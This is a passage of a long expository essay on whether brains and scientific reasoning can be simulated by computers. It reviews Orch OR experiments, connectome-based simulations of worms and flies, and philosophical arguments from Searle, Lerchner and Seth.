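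Several of the Gran Sasso physicists, including Diósi, have since warned against overinterpreting their experiment. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, report that the XENONnT dark-matter detector has raised the minimum *R*<sub>0</sub> to 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> metres, and that no experiment has tested Penrose's formula by itself. *Spontaneous wave function collapse from non-local gravitational self-energy* (2025) proposes a different gravitational model without the random noise that causes the radiation, so these limits do not apply to it.

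A direct test would put a fairly heavy object into a superposition and time its collapse. Penrose and others proposed using a mirror of about 10<sup>−12</sup> kilograms, whose superposition should collapse within 2 to 13 milliseconds by Penrose's formula. When Donadi and colleagues wrote, the largest molecules anyone had put into superpositions hundreds of nanometres wide weighed about 10<sup>−23</sup> kilograms.

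If such a test succeeded, it would support the view that quantum collapse is real and gravitational, but it would not show that collapse is non-computable. Diósi's version of collapse is also gravitational, and a computer can simulate it with random numbers.

### Ultraviolet light in microtubules

Supporters of Orch OR often cite an experiment on light as evidence that quantum effects survive in microtubules at room temperature. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and emits some of the energy as light. When many molecules share the absorbed energy, they can emit light faster together than any would alone, an effect called superradiance.

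In *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures* (2024), Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues measured the share of absorbed photons that tryptophan re-emitted. They used solutions of tubulin and microtubules from pig brains and corrected for light that other amino acids absorbed.

| Sample | Share re-emitted, 280 nm light | Share re-emitted, 295 nm light |
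|---|---|---|
| Free tryptophan | 12.4% | 11.4% |
| Tubulin | 10.6% | 10.9% |
| Microtubules | 17.6% | 14.7% |

Superradiance would explain the rise from tubulin to microtubules, but the evidence is indirect because Babcock and colleagues did not measure how quickly the light came out, which they say is also needed to establish the emission rate. They studied larger structures, such as the bundles of microtubules in nerve fibres, only in simulations. In a simulated centriole, a barrel-shaped structure made of 27 microtubules, the brightest state emitted light about 3,600 times faster than a single tryptophan. Adding disorder comparable to thermal energy at room temperature reduced this to about 20 times faster.

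*Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* (2026) argues that researchers should now measure coherence in microtubules directly. It overstates the increase from tubulin (6.8 per cent) to microtubules (17.6 per cent), because the tubulin figure lacks the correction for other amino acids.

Other experiments suggest that anaesthetics interfere with how this energy moves. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* (2026) cites measurements in which energy travelled 6.6 nanometres through microtubules without an anaesthetic, 5.8 with isoflurane and 5.6 with etomidate. All three distances are shorter than a single tubulin unit, about 8 nanometres long, whereas Orch OR needs a superposition across thousands of neurons.

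These experiments give some support to the claim that quantum effects occur in microtubules. They do not show that neurons use these effects to think, and the effects are computable. Babcock and colleagues used a conventional computer to predict the superradiance in structures with more than 100,000 tryptophans. They could do this because they considered only one absorbed photon at a time, which requires one number per tryptophan.

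A quantum computation across 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> tubulins, as Orch OR proposes, would be far harder to simulate, because the list of numbers describing it could double in length with each added tubulin. Engineers might then need quantum computers to simulate a brain, even though its behaviour would still be computable.

### Anaesthetised rats

The most direct evidence that microtubules affect consciousness comes from Michael Wiest's laboratory at Wellesley College. Khan and colleagues gave eight male rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules. They reasoned that the drug might delay unconsciousness if the anaesthetic isoflurane causes it partly by acting on microtubules. They placed each rat in a chamber with 4 per cent isoflurane and timed how long it took to lose the ability to turn itself over when placed on its back. The researchers taking the measurements did not know which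 rats had received the drug.

The rats took 69 seconds longer on average after the drug than before it (95 per cent confidence interval 37–109 seconds), and seven of the eight took longer. The difference was large, at 1.9 standard deviations. When Khan and colleagues left out eight outlying measurements, the interval fell to 13–43 seconds, and the difference was still statistically significant.

The main weakness is that every rat had its drug sessions after its control sessions. Rats can become tolerant to isoflurane, so they might have taken longer anyway. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could account for at most about 40 of the 69 seconds. But four rats they tested without the drug took 69 seconds longer in their last sessions than in their first, about 70 days earlier. After a break of 41 days, these rats' times rose by 4.5 seconds a day, the same rate as in the main group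 after the drug. A separate group given only dummy injections on the same schedule would have been a better control.

Some evidence suggests that the effect is real. *Conscious active inference II* (2025), also from Wiest's laboratory, cites a mouse study as dramatic confirmation that microtubule drugs affect isoflurane anaesthesia. *Quantum theories of consciousness* (2026) reports a broad replication with different microtubule drugs, but this may be the same mouse study.

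Even a reliable result would not show that a quantum process was responsible. Microtubules carry supplies within neurons, and Khan and colleagues accept that an anaesthetic might disrupt this transport and so weaken signals between neurons. They argue that their result still favours Orch OR, because the theory specifically predicted it and its rivals did not. This argument has some merit, but any theory in which microtubules matter to anaesthesia predicts much the same thing.

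*Quantum theories of consciousness* proposes a better test. Researchers would measure quantum signals in microtubules under several anaesthetics at different doses, and check whether the anaesthetics that weaken the signals most are also the strongest in patients. So far, researchers have found such a match only in computer models. A positive result would link quantum effects to consciousness, but it would not show that they improve reasoning.

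### Evidence for a non-computable collapse

A complete theory of collapse must specify when a superposition collapses and which of its states survives. Penrose's formula gives only the time of collapse, and a pocket calculator can evaluate it. If collapse is non-computable in a way that helps people think, the non-computable part is probably the selection of the surviving state.

In ordinary quantum mechanics, which state survives a collapse is random, with probabilities that a computer can calculate. If collapses in microtubules follow these probabilities, a program that uses random numbers can reproduce what they contribute to thought. The third claim would be true only if the results departed from these probabilities in a way that helps people reach correct answers.

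To support Penrose's claim, physicists would first need an exact law for which state survives collapse, and a proof that no program can approximate what the law predicts. They would then have to observe the predicted results in the laboratory, in cases where computable theories predict something else. Biologists would also have to show that the same process occurs in neurons and affects people's judgements. Penrose has not proposed such a law, so no experiment could test the claim. The underground searches assumed random collapse, and the experiments on microtubules and anaesthesia did not examine which state any collapse produced.

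## What has neuroscience found about whether brains can be simulated?

Physicists cannot yet test Penrose's claim about collapse, but neuroscientists can examine the computability premise by writing programs that imitate nervous systems and finding out where they fail. A program that only reproduces the recordings used to build it provides little evidence, since a stored table could do the same. A compact program provides better evidence when it correctly predicts something that wasn't used to build it, such as how a neuron responds to a new stimulus or which cells an animal needs in order to feed.

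It would be evidence against the premise if models stopped improving and still failed to match the animal, even as researchers kept adding data and biological detail. A lasting gap would suggest that brains do something no program can, although someone might still find a better program later. The gap would also have to affect performance, not only the exact timing of the neurons' signals.

### One neuron

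In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the nerve impulse, based on experiments with a squid nerve fibre thick enough to hold an electrode. An impulse is a brief swing in the voltage across the cell's membrane, which happens when charged atoms flow through channels in it. The main equation adds up the currents:

*C* d*V*/d*t* = *I* − *g*<sub>Na</sub>*m*<sup>3</sup>*h*(*V* − *E*<sub>Na</sub>) − *g*<sub>K</sub>*n*<sup>4</sup>(*V* − *E*<sub>K</sub>) − *g*<sub>L</sub>(*V* − *E*<sub>L</sub>)

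Here *V* is the voltage, *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and *I* is any current the experimenter supplies. The other three terms are the sodium current, the potassium current and a small leak current. Each *g* is the maximum conductance of its channels, and each *E* is the voltage at which its current stops. *m*, *h* and *n* lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels are open, and each depends on *V* through its own equation. A rise in voltage quickly opens the sodium channels, which raises the voltage further. More slowly, the sodium channels shut and the potassium channels open, and the voltage falls again.

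Hodgkin and Huxley fitted these equations to currents they had measured while holding the voltage at fixed levels, so the data contained no travelling impulses. The equations still produced an impulse of the right shape, which travelled at 18.8 metres per second, compared with 21.2 for the real one.

A neuron in the cortex is more complicated than a squid's nerve fibre because its branches receive thousands of inputs. Modellers divide it into many short compartments and give each one equations of the Hodgkin–Huxley kind. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) trained artificial neural networks to predict how a detailed model of this kind would respond to its inputs. Accurate predictions required a network with seven layers. According to ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a summary from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, the network needed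 about 600 to 900 of the simple units that make up artificial networks.

Beniaguev and colleagues' result gives an idea of how complicated neurons are. It does not prove that a computer can reproduce one, because they imitated a model that was already a computer program, so their work could not have revealed anything non-computational in a living cell. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* repeats the exercise with models of human cells. With 128 units per layer, networks of every depth predicted the human models less accurately than the corresponding rat models. A faithful simulation of a human brain may therefore need more computation per neuron than one of a rat's.

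### The worm with a complete wiring diagram

Nobody has built a simulation that does everything the roundworm *C. elegans* does, although it ought to be the easiest animal to simulate. It is a millimetre long, its usual hermaphrodite form has 300 neurons, and biologists published a map of the connections between them forty years ago, in 1986. Sceptics could fairly ask why, if brains are computable, nobody has fully simulated such a small one.

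Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, mostly blame missing measurements. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly or quickly one affects another. Researchers have recorded the electrical behaviour of only a few of the worm's ion channels, so modellers borrow values from other species. No recording covers 90 per cent or more of the worm's neurons. One of the larger data sets covers about 150 head neurons in about 60 freely moving worms, measured 1.7 times a second for a total of about 1,000 minutes.

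Many of the worm's signals also bypass the wiring. Its neurons release more than 300 kinds of neuropeptide, small molecules that can reach cells with no direct connection to the sender. In one experiment, researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those the wiring diagram suggested. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides.

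Incomplete models can still reproduce some behaviour. BAAIWorm, a worm simulation published in 2024, has 136 detailed neurons with 14 types of ion channel, which control a simulated body with 96 muscles. The body's movements change the neurons' sensory input, and the virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical as a real one does. Its developers checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings and inferred values for the rest from groups of similar cells.

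Simeon and colleagues instead ignored the biology and trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict the neurons' future activity. The best networks stayed accurate for roughly 20 to 30 steps of about 0.7 seconds each. For one type of network, each doubling of the training data cut the prediction error by about 36%. If that trend continued, predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

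Nobody knows whether the trend would continue that far. But an error that shrinks as data accumulate does not count against the computability premise. The worm would count against it if researchers measured every neuron and its chemistry and the models still stopped improving.

Wiring also varies more from worm to worm than the single published map suggests. As many as 40 to 50 per cent of the connections can differ between two hermaphrodites of the same age. Both worms still crawl, feed and learn, so a program probably doesn't need one exact wiring diagram to simulate these behaviours.

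### Fly brains

The fruit fly's central brain has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues turned a map of that brain into a working model with 127,400 neurons and about 50 million connections. All the neurons follow the same simple rule. Excitatory inputs raise a neuron's voltage, inhibitory inputs lower it, and between inputs it drifts back to a resting level of −52 millivolts. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, passes a signal to the neurons it connects to, and resets. The strength of each connection is proportional to its number of synapses, the contact points between two neurons.

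Shiu and colleagues took almost all the numbers in the model from earlier work and were free to choose only the effect of a single synapse. With their value, the model's equations imply that a resting neuron fires if signals arrive through about 160 excitatory synapses at once.

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, a tubular mouthpart, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts its largest segment. When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 signals per second, MN9 fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

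They then predicted what would happen if they activated each of 106 types of neuron, and used light to activate the same types in living flies:

| Model's prediction | Fly extended its proboscis | Fly did not |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | 10 | 1 |
| No extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right 95 per cent of the time, but one that always predicted "no extension" would have scored 87 per cent, because most types of neuron have no effect on the proboscis. The better evidence is that 10 of its 11 positive predictions were correct. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91 per cent agreed with experiment, or 84 per cent without the proboscis predictions. Biologists had thought that activating certain taste neurons, called Ir94e, attracted the fly, but the model predicted that these neurons inhibit feeding, and experiments in living flies confirmed this.

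Most of the model's mistakes have likely biological explanations. Its neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model therefore misses cases where a neuron in a real fly triggers a movement by silencing another neuron that was holding the movement back. It also wrongly predicted that a type of neuron called Usnea has no role in starting to feed. Neurons need a particular gene to process neuropeptides, which are chemical signals that the model leaves out. When Shiu and colleagues blocked this gene only in Usnea, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced, which suggests that Usnea uses these signals.

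In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used wiring to model the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types. They assumed that neurons of the same type have the same properties, which reduced the number of unknown values from more than a million to 734. They estimated these values by training the network to detect motion in film clips, without using any recordings from flies' neurons.

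They trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with the results of 26 experimental studies. Biologists already knew whether 32 types of cell respond more to brightening or to darkening, and the median prediction was right for all 32. The network also correctly predicted that two groups of cells, T4 and T5, detect motion. Training was essential for predicting responses to motion. Networks with the same wiring but random values predicted these poorly, although they predicted responses to brightness well.

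The 50 versions solved the problem in different ways. In some, T4c cells responded to upward motion, as they do in flies. In others, they responded to downward motion or to no particular direction. These three groups had almost the same average error on the film clips (5.30, 5.32 and 5.36). To explain how a fly sees, biologists have to find out which solution the fly uses, but an engineer who only needed a motion detector could use any of them. The computability premise is closer to the engineer's requirement because it concerns performance.

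### Did a company upload a fly?

In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, released a video of a virtual fly that walks around a sandpit, looks for pieces of banana and stops to groom itself. Beside it, moving dots represent the activity of a simulated brain. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that this brain has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses and is connected to a body in a physics simulator. Carboncopies, a brain emulation organisation, reports that Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

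Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was more modest and described the fly as "still very much a work-in-progress". Critics objected to the word "uploaded", and one response was titled *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. Nobody can tell from a video whether a model is an "emulation" as Zanichelli and colleagues use the word, because they reserve it for a model that produces an animal's behaviour through the same internal causes as the animal's brain, at some chosen level of detail.

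A preprint that appeared about two weeks later shows why. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that the preprint's researchers used a network based on the roundworm's wiring to control a virtual fly's body. A worm has no legs, so its wiring cannot be the reason the virtual fly walks. Deep learning can evidently adapt the wrong brain to a body, so realistic movement is weak evidence that a model has the right brain. Such demonstrations need a check like Shiu and colleagues' test with shuffled connections.

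Even a perfect model of a fly's brain might not reproduce the fly's behaviour. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes a map of the fly's entire nervous system, published in June 2026, in which many local circuits share control of behaviour.

### Mice and people

Nobody can yet build a comparable model of a mouse or human brain from measurements. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers can record about a million neurons at once in a mouse, or roughly 1 per cent of its brain. The largest human sample mapped in enough detail to show synapses is about a cubic millimetre of cortex. It contains about 16,000 identified cells, and researchers have fully checked the shapes and connections of 104 neurons. To test hardware, some groups have run simulations with nearly as many neurons as a human brain but simplified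 biology. These simulations show that a computer can run a network of that size, but they aren't evidence that the network thinks.

Researchers can still predict how parts of a mammal's brain will respond without copying their wiring. In 2025 Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues published a "foundation model" of the mouse visual cortex. They recorded neurons in many mice watching films and trained a large artificial neural network to predict the responses. With a little extra data from a new mouse, the network could predict that animal's responses. It also predicted responses to kinds of image that weren't in its training data, such as patterns of moving dots.

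A neuron in the visual cortex responds somewhat differently each time the mouse sees the same film, and models of this kind mainly predict the part of the response that repeats. The rest of the response could come from random noise, or from hunger, attention and other states that the researchers did not measure. A non-computational process could also contribute, but nothing in the recordings suggests one.

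Centaur, also published in 2025, predicts people's choices without modelling the brain. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues took a language model made by Meta and trained it further on written records of 160 psychology experiments, covering more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. It predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than nearly all the specialised models psychologists had built for those experiments. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed a task's story or structure.

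Critics deny that this makes Centaur a model of the human mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people usually manage about seven. When researchers at Zhejiang University replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to choose option A, Centaur often still gave the answers that people had given to the original task. It may therefore have relied more on patterns in the data than on understanding the questions.

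These are serious objections to using Centaur to explain how people think. They matter less for the computability premise, which does not require a program to share human weaknesses such as a short memory. But the experiments are weak evidence for that premise, because choosing between two gambles in a laboratory is much easier than choosing a research problem.

### Is the brain a computer?

Many researchers who study the brain reject the idea that it is a computer. Most of their arguments are about how to explain the brain rather than whether it can be simulated, and a computer can simulate many things that are not computers.

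In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder illustrated an alternative to the view that thinking is computation by comparing two devices for keeping a steam engine at a steady speed. A computational device would repeatedly measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction and adjust the valve. The governor that James Watt used has two weighted arms on a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and begin to close the valve, which slows the engine down without any part of the governor calculating anything. Van Gelder proposed that thinking is more like Watt's governor, and is best explained with equations that describe how multiple quantities continuously influence one another.

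His example counts against the computational theory of mind but not against the computability premise, because engineers can solve the governor's equations on a digital computer. The computational device in his comparison would also do the same job as the governor.

Gualtiero Piccinini and Sonya Bahar argued in 2013 that neurons compute, but in a way that differs from both analogue and digital computers. A neuron either fires or does not, so its signals are unlike the smoothly varying quantities in an analogue computer. They are also unlike the digits in a digital computer, because what usually matters is how often and exactly when the neuron fires, and these vary continuously. If this is right, a digital program that simulates neurons has to approximate these rates and times, as the Hodgkin–Huxley model already does.

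In *'The Brain, In Theory,' an excerpt*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette argues more broadly that brains are not computers, because a computer must be programmable and brains are not. Evolution does not produce instructions for a chosen goal, and genes do not specify the strength of each synapse. Learning changes synapses, but only through particular biological processes, so a cat cannot program itself to play chess. McCulloch and Pitts proved that networks of idealised neurons can carry out any logical function, but only if somebody is free to choose the connections. Brette replies that a pile of transistors, which is not a computer, could do the same if somebody wired it up.

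He extends this conclusion from brains to people, which seems wrong by his own definition. He calls a system programmable if a user can give it instructions that make it behave in a certain way. The clerks on whom Turing modelled his machine were programmable in this sense, because they carried out whatever calculation their written instructions described.

Brette's better point about models is that modellers usually fix the strengths of connections before running a simulation, while in a living brain they keep changing. Shiu and colleagues fixed theirs, so their simulated fly could not form lasting memories by changing its synapses. Modellers can remedy this by adding equations for how synapses change, but that makes the program longer and the missing measurements more important. Brette treats whether the brain computes as a separate question from whether it is a computer.

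Brette (2026) adds in a talk abstract, *Brains beyond computers*, that concepts such as computation, information and prediction are poorly suited to biological cognition, because nobody engineered living things. If so, neuroscientists who think in these terms may be measuring the wrong things, which could delay a good simulation but would not make one impossible.

The dispute continues. The Transmitter's *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?* (2026), released on 2 December, is a debate between the neuroscientists Luiz Pessoa and Xaq Pitkow and the philosopher Luis Favela about the nature of brain computation and whether "computation" is a suitable word for brain activity. Either answer to the second question is compatible with the computability premise. Pitkow had said in an earlier interview that he hoped to find principles that make the brain understandable (Middlebrooks,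 2025, *Xaq Pitkow shares his principles for studying cognition in our imperfect brains*). Kelty-Stephen, Cisek and colleagues (2022), including Favela, say that the brain-as-computer metaphor gave the science of the mind a material basis.

Ari Schulman's objection in *Why Minds Are Not Like Computers* (2009) has more practical consequences. He points out that engineers build computers in separate layers, so a person can use a program to sort a list without knowing about transistors, and the same program can run on very different hardware. Many AI researchers assumed that minds have similar layers and that they could therefore copy the mind's "program" and ignore the brain. Schulman describes how they kept moving to lower layers. In the 1950s they tried to write down the rules of reasoning, later they turned to general methods of learning, and some finally proposed copying the brain neuron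 by neuron.

If the brain has no separate layers, a modeller cannot assume that modelling neurons is enough either. The worm's neuropeptides, for example, carry signals that a model of the wiring leaves out. There is some reason for optimism, because Shiu and colleagues predicted much of the fly's feeding circuit while treating every neuron as the same simple unit. But feeding and grooming are simple behaviours, and the details their model left out might matter much more to reasoning.

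Schulman allows that some lower level of the mind may be computational even if the highest levels are not, so his objection does not rule out simulating a brain. If he is right, though, the simulation could require far more computation. His objection is weaker against programs that learn a skill directly. In 2009 he wrote that children's stories were still too difficult for computers. Language models can now answer questions about such stories, and their developers did not have to copy a brain at any level.

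## Do arguments about understanding and consciousness limit what machines can do?

By the late 1970s, programs at Yale could answer questions about very simple stories, and their designers claimed that the programs understood the stories. Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, gives the example of Jack and Jill going up the hill to fetch a pail of water. Such a program could say who went up the hill and why. After reading about the work, John Searle devised the Chinese room to show that the designers were wrong. He argued that such a machine would not understand anything, even if it performed perfectly.

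### The Chinese room

In *Can Computers Think?*, Searle asks you to imagine yourself in a locked room with baskets of Chinese symbols, although you know no Chinese. A rule book in English tells you which symbols to pass out when others come in, and it identifies them only by shape. Unknown to you, the people outside regard the incoming symbols as questions and yours as answers. Your answers are as good as a native speaker's, but you don't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the rule book as a program has nothing you lack, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

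The story supports a short general argument:

1. A program consists entirely of rules for handling symbols by their form, or syntax.
2. Minds have thoughts that are about things, which gives them meaning, or semantics.
3. Syntax alone is not enough for semantics.
4. So running a program is never enough by itself to give something a mind.

Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine. He thought that an artificial molecule-for-molecule copy of a person would presumably think too.

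Searle expected computers to become much better at simulating human behaviour, and considered this irrelevant to his argument. Suppose the questions coming into his Chinese room are about physics, and the answers are as good as an expert's. The room would produce correct derivations and sensible proposals for experiments, written out by somebody who doesn't know that they concern physics. Physicists who read Chinese could check and publish them. So even if Searle is right, a machine without understanding could do excellent theoretical work. But he only supposes that a good enough program exists, so the Chinese room isn't evidence that anyone can write one.

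Searle's "key distinction" is between simulation and duplication. A simulated warehouse fire doesn't burn anything down, and he thinks a simulated mind doesn't have thoughts. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, points out that a graphics chip can simulate photosynthesis perfectly without making any glucose. A simulated chemist could still design a drug, but someone would have to make it.

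### The systems and robot replies

The systems reply is that you are only one component of the room, like a computer's central processor, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the whole system, like you, has no way to get from the symbols to their meanings. This answer is not decisive, because a whole can have abilities that its parts lack, just as a brain can understand English although no single neuron does. Searle would say that brains have the causal powers needed for understanding and programs do not, but the story of the room does not establish this.

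The robot reply is that a program would understand if it controlled a robot with cameras and limbs, because its symbols would be causally connected to real things. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot's skull, still shuffling symbols. When the robot picks up a hamburger, he receives a symbol but cannot know that a hamburger caused it. A program with cameras and arms could run experiments regardless of who is right about understanding.

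Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, ask whether Searle's argument applies only to programs that follow explicit rules for symbols, or also to neural networks. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, answer that Searle always meant it to cover every program. A person with enough time could do a neural network's arithmetic by hand, so the same thought experiment can be applied to a neural network.

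### Does computation depend on an observer?

Searle's claim that a wall implements any program is part of a wider objection that what an object computes depends on who interprets it. Hilary Putnam made a similar argument in 1988. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B and A. A rock's atoms are always moving, so its exact physical state differs at each of three successive moments. If we label the first and third states "A" and the second "B", the rock has gone through the program's states. If every rock runs every program in this way, running the right program can't be what makes something conscious, unless rocks are conscious too.

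The usual reply, from David Chalmers and others, is that the rock, like Searle's wall, lacks the right causal structure, because different inputs would not have led it through the program's other steps. Putnam argued that sufficiently contrived labels can cover those other inputs too, and philosophers still disagree about which labels to allow.

Even a fixed causal structure leaves some choice about which function a device computes. Consider a device that outputs 5 volts when both its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means 1 and 0 volts means 0, the device computes "and", because it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If we swap the meanings, the same device computes "or".

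This ambiguity does not make computers less useful. Anyone who chooses one reading of the voltages and keeps to it will get correct answers every time. Nobody can get answers from the rock this way, because we would have to work out the program's states ourselves before we could match them to the rock's.

Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, developed the objection further in March 2026. PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) notes that he was not speaking for his employer. He starts from the usual account of implementation, in which a mapping *f* connects physical states to abstract ones. If the machine moves from physical state *p* to *p*′ while the program moves from *A* to *A*′, then *f*(*p*) must equal *A* and *f*(*p*′) must equal *A*′. Lerchner argues that *f* can exist only in the mind of a "mapmaker", a conscious being who decides which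 physical states count as the same symbol. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is physically real, but it makes no difference to the program if both voltages count as 1. The same series of voltages could also represent a melody, that melody backwards, or a list of share prices.

He concludes that consciousness has to come before computation and so cannot result from it. The "abstraction fallacy" is mistaking a description of a physical process for the process itself.

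A defender of machine consciousness can reply that what matters is the causal pattern in the machine, which exists whether or not anybody describes it. Bishop and Nasuto consider a version of this reply, in which a mechanism's causal organisation determines what it computes. They answer that an observer still has to decide which physical states belong together, so the computation remains a description. They may be right about the word "computation", but their answer doesn't show that causal organisation can't produce experience. They offer a separate argument for that, based on metabolism.

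Lerchner's account implies that a machine's lack of experience does not affect its answers. He says that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and would switch the same way even if its symbols referred to nothing. He describes highly capable general AI as a sophisticated "non-sentient tool".

### Consciousness and life

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (January 2026) that consciousness probably depends on being alive. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals by flexible means, so it is mainly about doing things. Consciousness is mostly about having experiences, such as the taste of coffee. People tend to assume the two go together because they do in humans.

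Seth's positive case begins with conscious perception, which he thinks is the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory signals. The brain also makes guesses about the state of its own body, and uses them to keep quantities such as heart rate and blood oxygen within safe limits. On this view, emotions and moods are how that regulation feels. The regulation extends down to the metabolism of each cell, and a computer has no metabolism.

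Seth also criticises Chalmers's thought experiment in which silicon parts gradually replace a person's neurons while everything continues to work as before. He doubts that such parts are possible. Some neurons apparently fire to clear away metabolic waste, so an exact replacement would need a metabolism too. That is a good objection to perfect replacement, but a simulation that reproduced a scientist's abilities would only need to capture how this firing affects her thinking.

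Seth admits that he has no conclusive argument and that his is a minority view. One of his reasons is that everything most people agree is conscious is also alive. This is weak evidence, because until recently everything that could hold a conversation was alive too. In a longer paper, *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he accepts that life need not be carbon-based and says he is not trying to show that a conscious artefact is impossible.

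His conclusions about intelligence are much more limited. He considers today's AI arguably intelligent in some ways and expects it to become more so. He suggests that continuous and random processes may matter for aspects of the mind besides consciousness, but he accepts that computers can approximate such processes. He does not claim that the role of these processes puts any intellectual task beyond computers.

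Bishop and Nasuto take a stronger biological view, arguing that nothing matters to a system unless it maintains itself and could fail to survive. They cite a robot that was controlled by living rat neurons in a dish and showed no sign of agency, and conclude that nerve tissue is not enough without the rest of a living body. This is weak evidence, since few theories predict agency in a small culture of neurons steering a robot. They also describe a "zombie mouse" that behaves exactly like a real mouse but has no inner life. If such a mouse is possible, a zombie scientist might be possible too.

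### Which objections concern performance?

Campero and colleagues classify 14 objections to consciousness in digital AI by level and by force. An objection's level depends on whether it concerns which outputs a system gives for which inputs, the procedure that produces them, or the physical material that carries out the procedure. The weakest objections only deny that computation is what makes a system conscious, stronger ones say that digital consciousness would be very hard to achieve, and the strongest say that it is impossible.

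They do not take sides, and their subject is consciousness rather than scientific skill. But only objections at the input–output level directly deny that a digital machine could match human behaviour. Applied to performance, some of their examples sort as follows:

| Objection | Level | Does it deny matching behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel's theorem (Lucas, Penrose) | Input–output | Yes |
| Chaotic links between brain, body and world (Landgrebe and Smith) | Input–output | Yes |
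| The computation is too large | Input–output | In practice |
| Analogue processing is necessary | Procedure | Only if it does something non-computable |
| The causal structure of computers is wrong | Physical | No |
| Life is necessary | Physical | No |
| Quantum properties are necessary | Physical | Only if they do something non-computable |

The objection about causal structure comes from integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by how a system's parts affect one another. A network whose signals run only forwards, with no loops, scores zero. Such a network can produce any pattern of outputs from inputs, so, as Campero and colleagues point out, the theory implies that an unconscious system can do whatever a conscious one does. The unconscious system might need to be much larger, though, because a network without loops needs a new copy of its parts for each step that a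 looped network repeats.

Campero and colleagues leave the Chinese room out of their classification because people interpret it in several ways. Searle himself grants that a machine could behave as if it understood, but denies that it would understand.

### Does science need conscious understanding?

Roger Penrose and Mark Bishop both argue that a lack of understanding limits what machines can do. Penrose believes that conscious understanding involves something non-computable, so a computer should fail at some mathematics. His case depends on the argument from Gödel's theorem. Bishop instead points to mistakes that AI systems have made. Apple's assistant Siri accepted a request to add a litre of books to a shopping list. An image classifier identified a slightly altered toy turtle as a rifle from every angle tested, while people still saw a turtle. Bishop argues that people recognise the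 turtle because they understand what turtles are, whereas computers understand nothing. He also thinks this is why machines had made so little progress in applying knowledge from one field to another.

To turn this into a limit on AI, Bishop needs the extra premise that some scientific work can be done well only by something that consciously understands it. The Chinese room argument, which he endorses, does not support this premise. If the person in the room can give perfect answers without understanding Chinese, then a lack of understanding is not enough to explain a program's bad answers, and Siri's mistake might have come from a bad program.

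A better argument for the premise is that conscious understanding affects what people do. A chemist who grasps why a reaction failed will choose a better experiment next time. But something else might produce the same effect in a machine. Pain makes a person pull a hand away from a hot stove, and a heat sensor can make a robot do the same without pain. Seth notes that nobody, as far as he knows, has claimed that AlphaFold is conscious, yet it does useful scientific work.

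A weaker version of the premise is more plausible. Conscious understanding might be an efficient way to do research, and an unconscious program might need far more computing power or data to achieve the same results. That would make AI scientists more expensive, and perhaps impractical, but not impossible.

To test the premise fairly, its supporters would have to say in advance which tasks require understanding. Bishop's emphasis on moving between fields suggests one such task. Researchers could give a system a report of an unfamiliar experiment whose result is impossible for a reason known only in another field, and see whether its answer identifies the problem. Judges could compare its answers with human scientists' answers without knowing which were which. A single failure would show little, because the system might lack the relevant training, but failures that persisted as programs and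 training improved would be better evidence for the premise.

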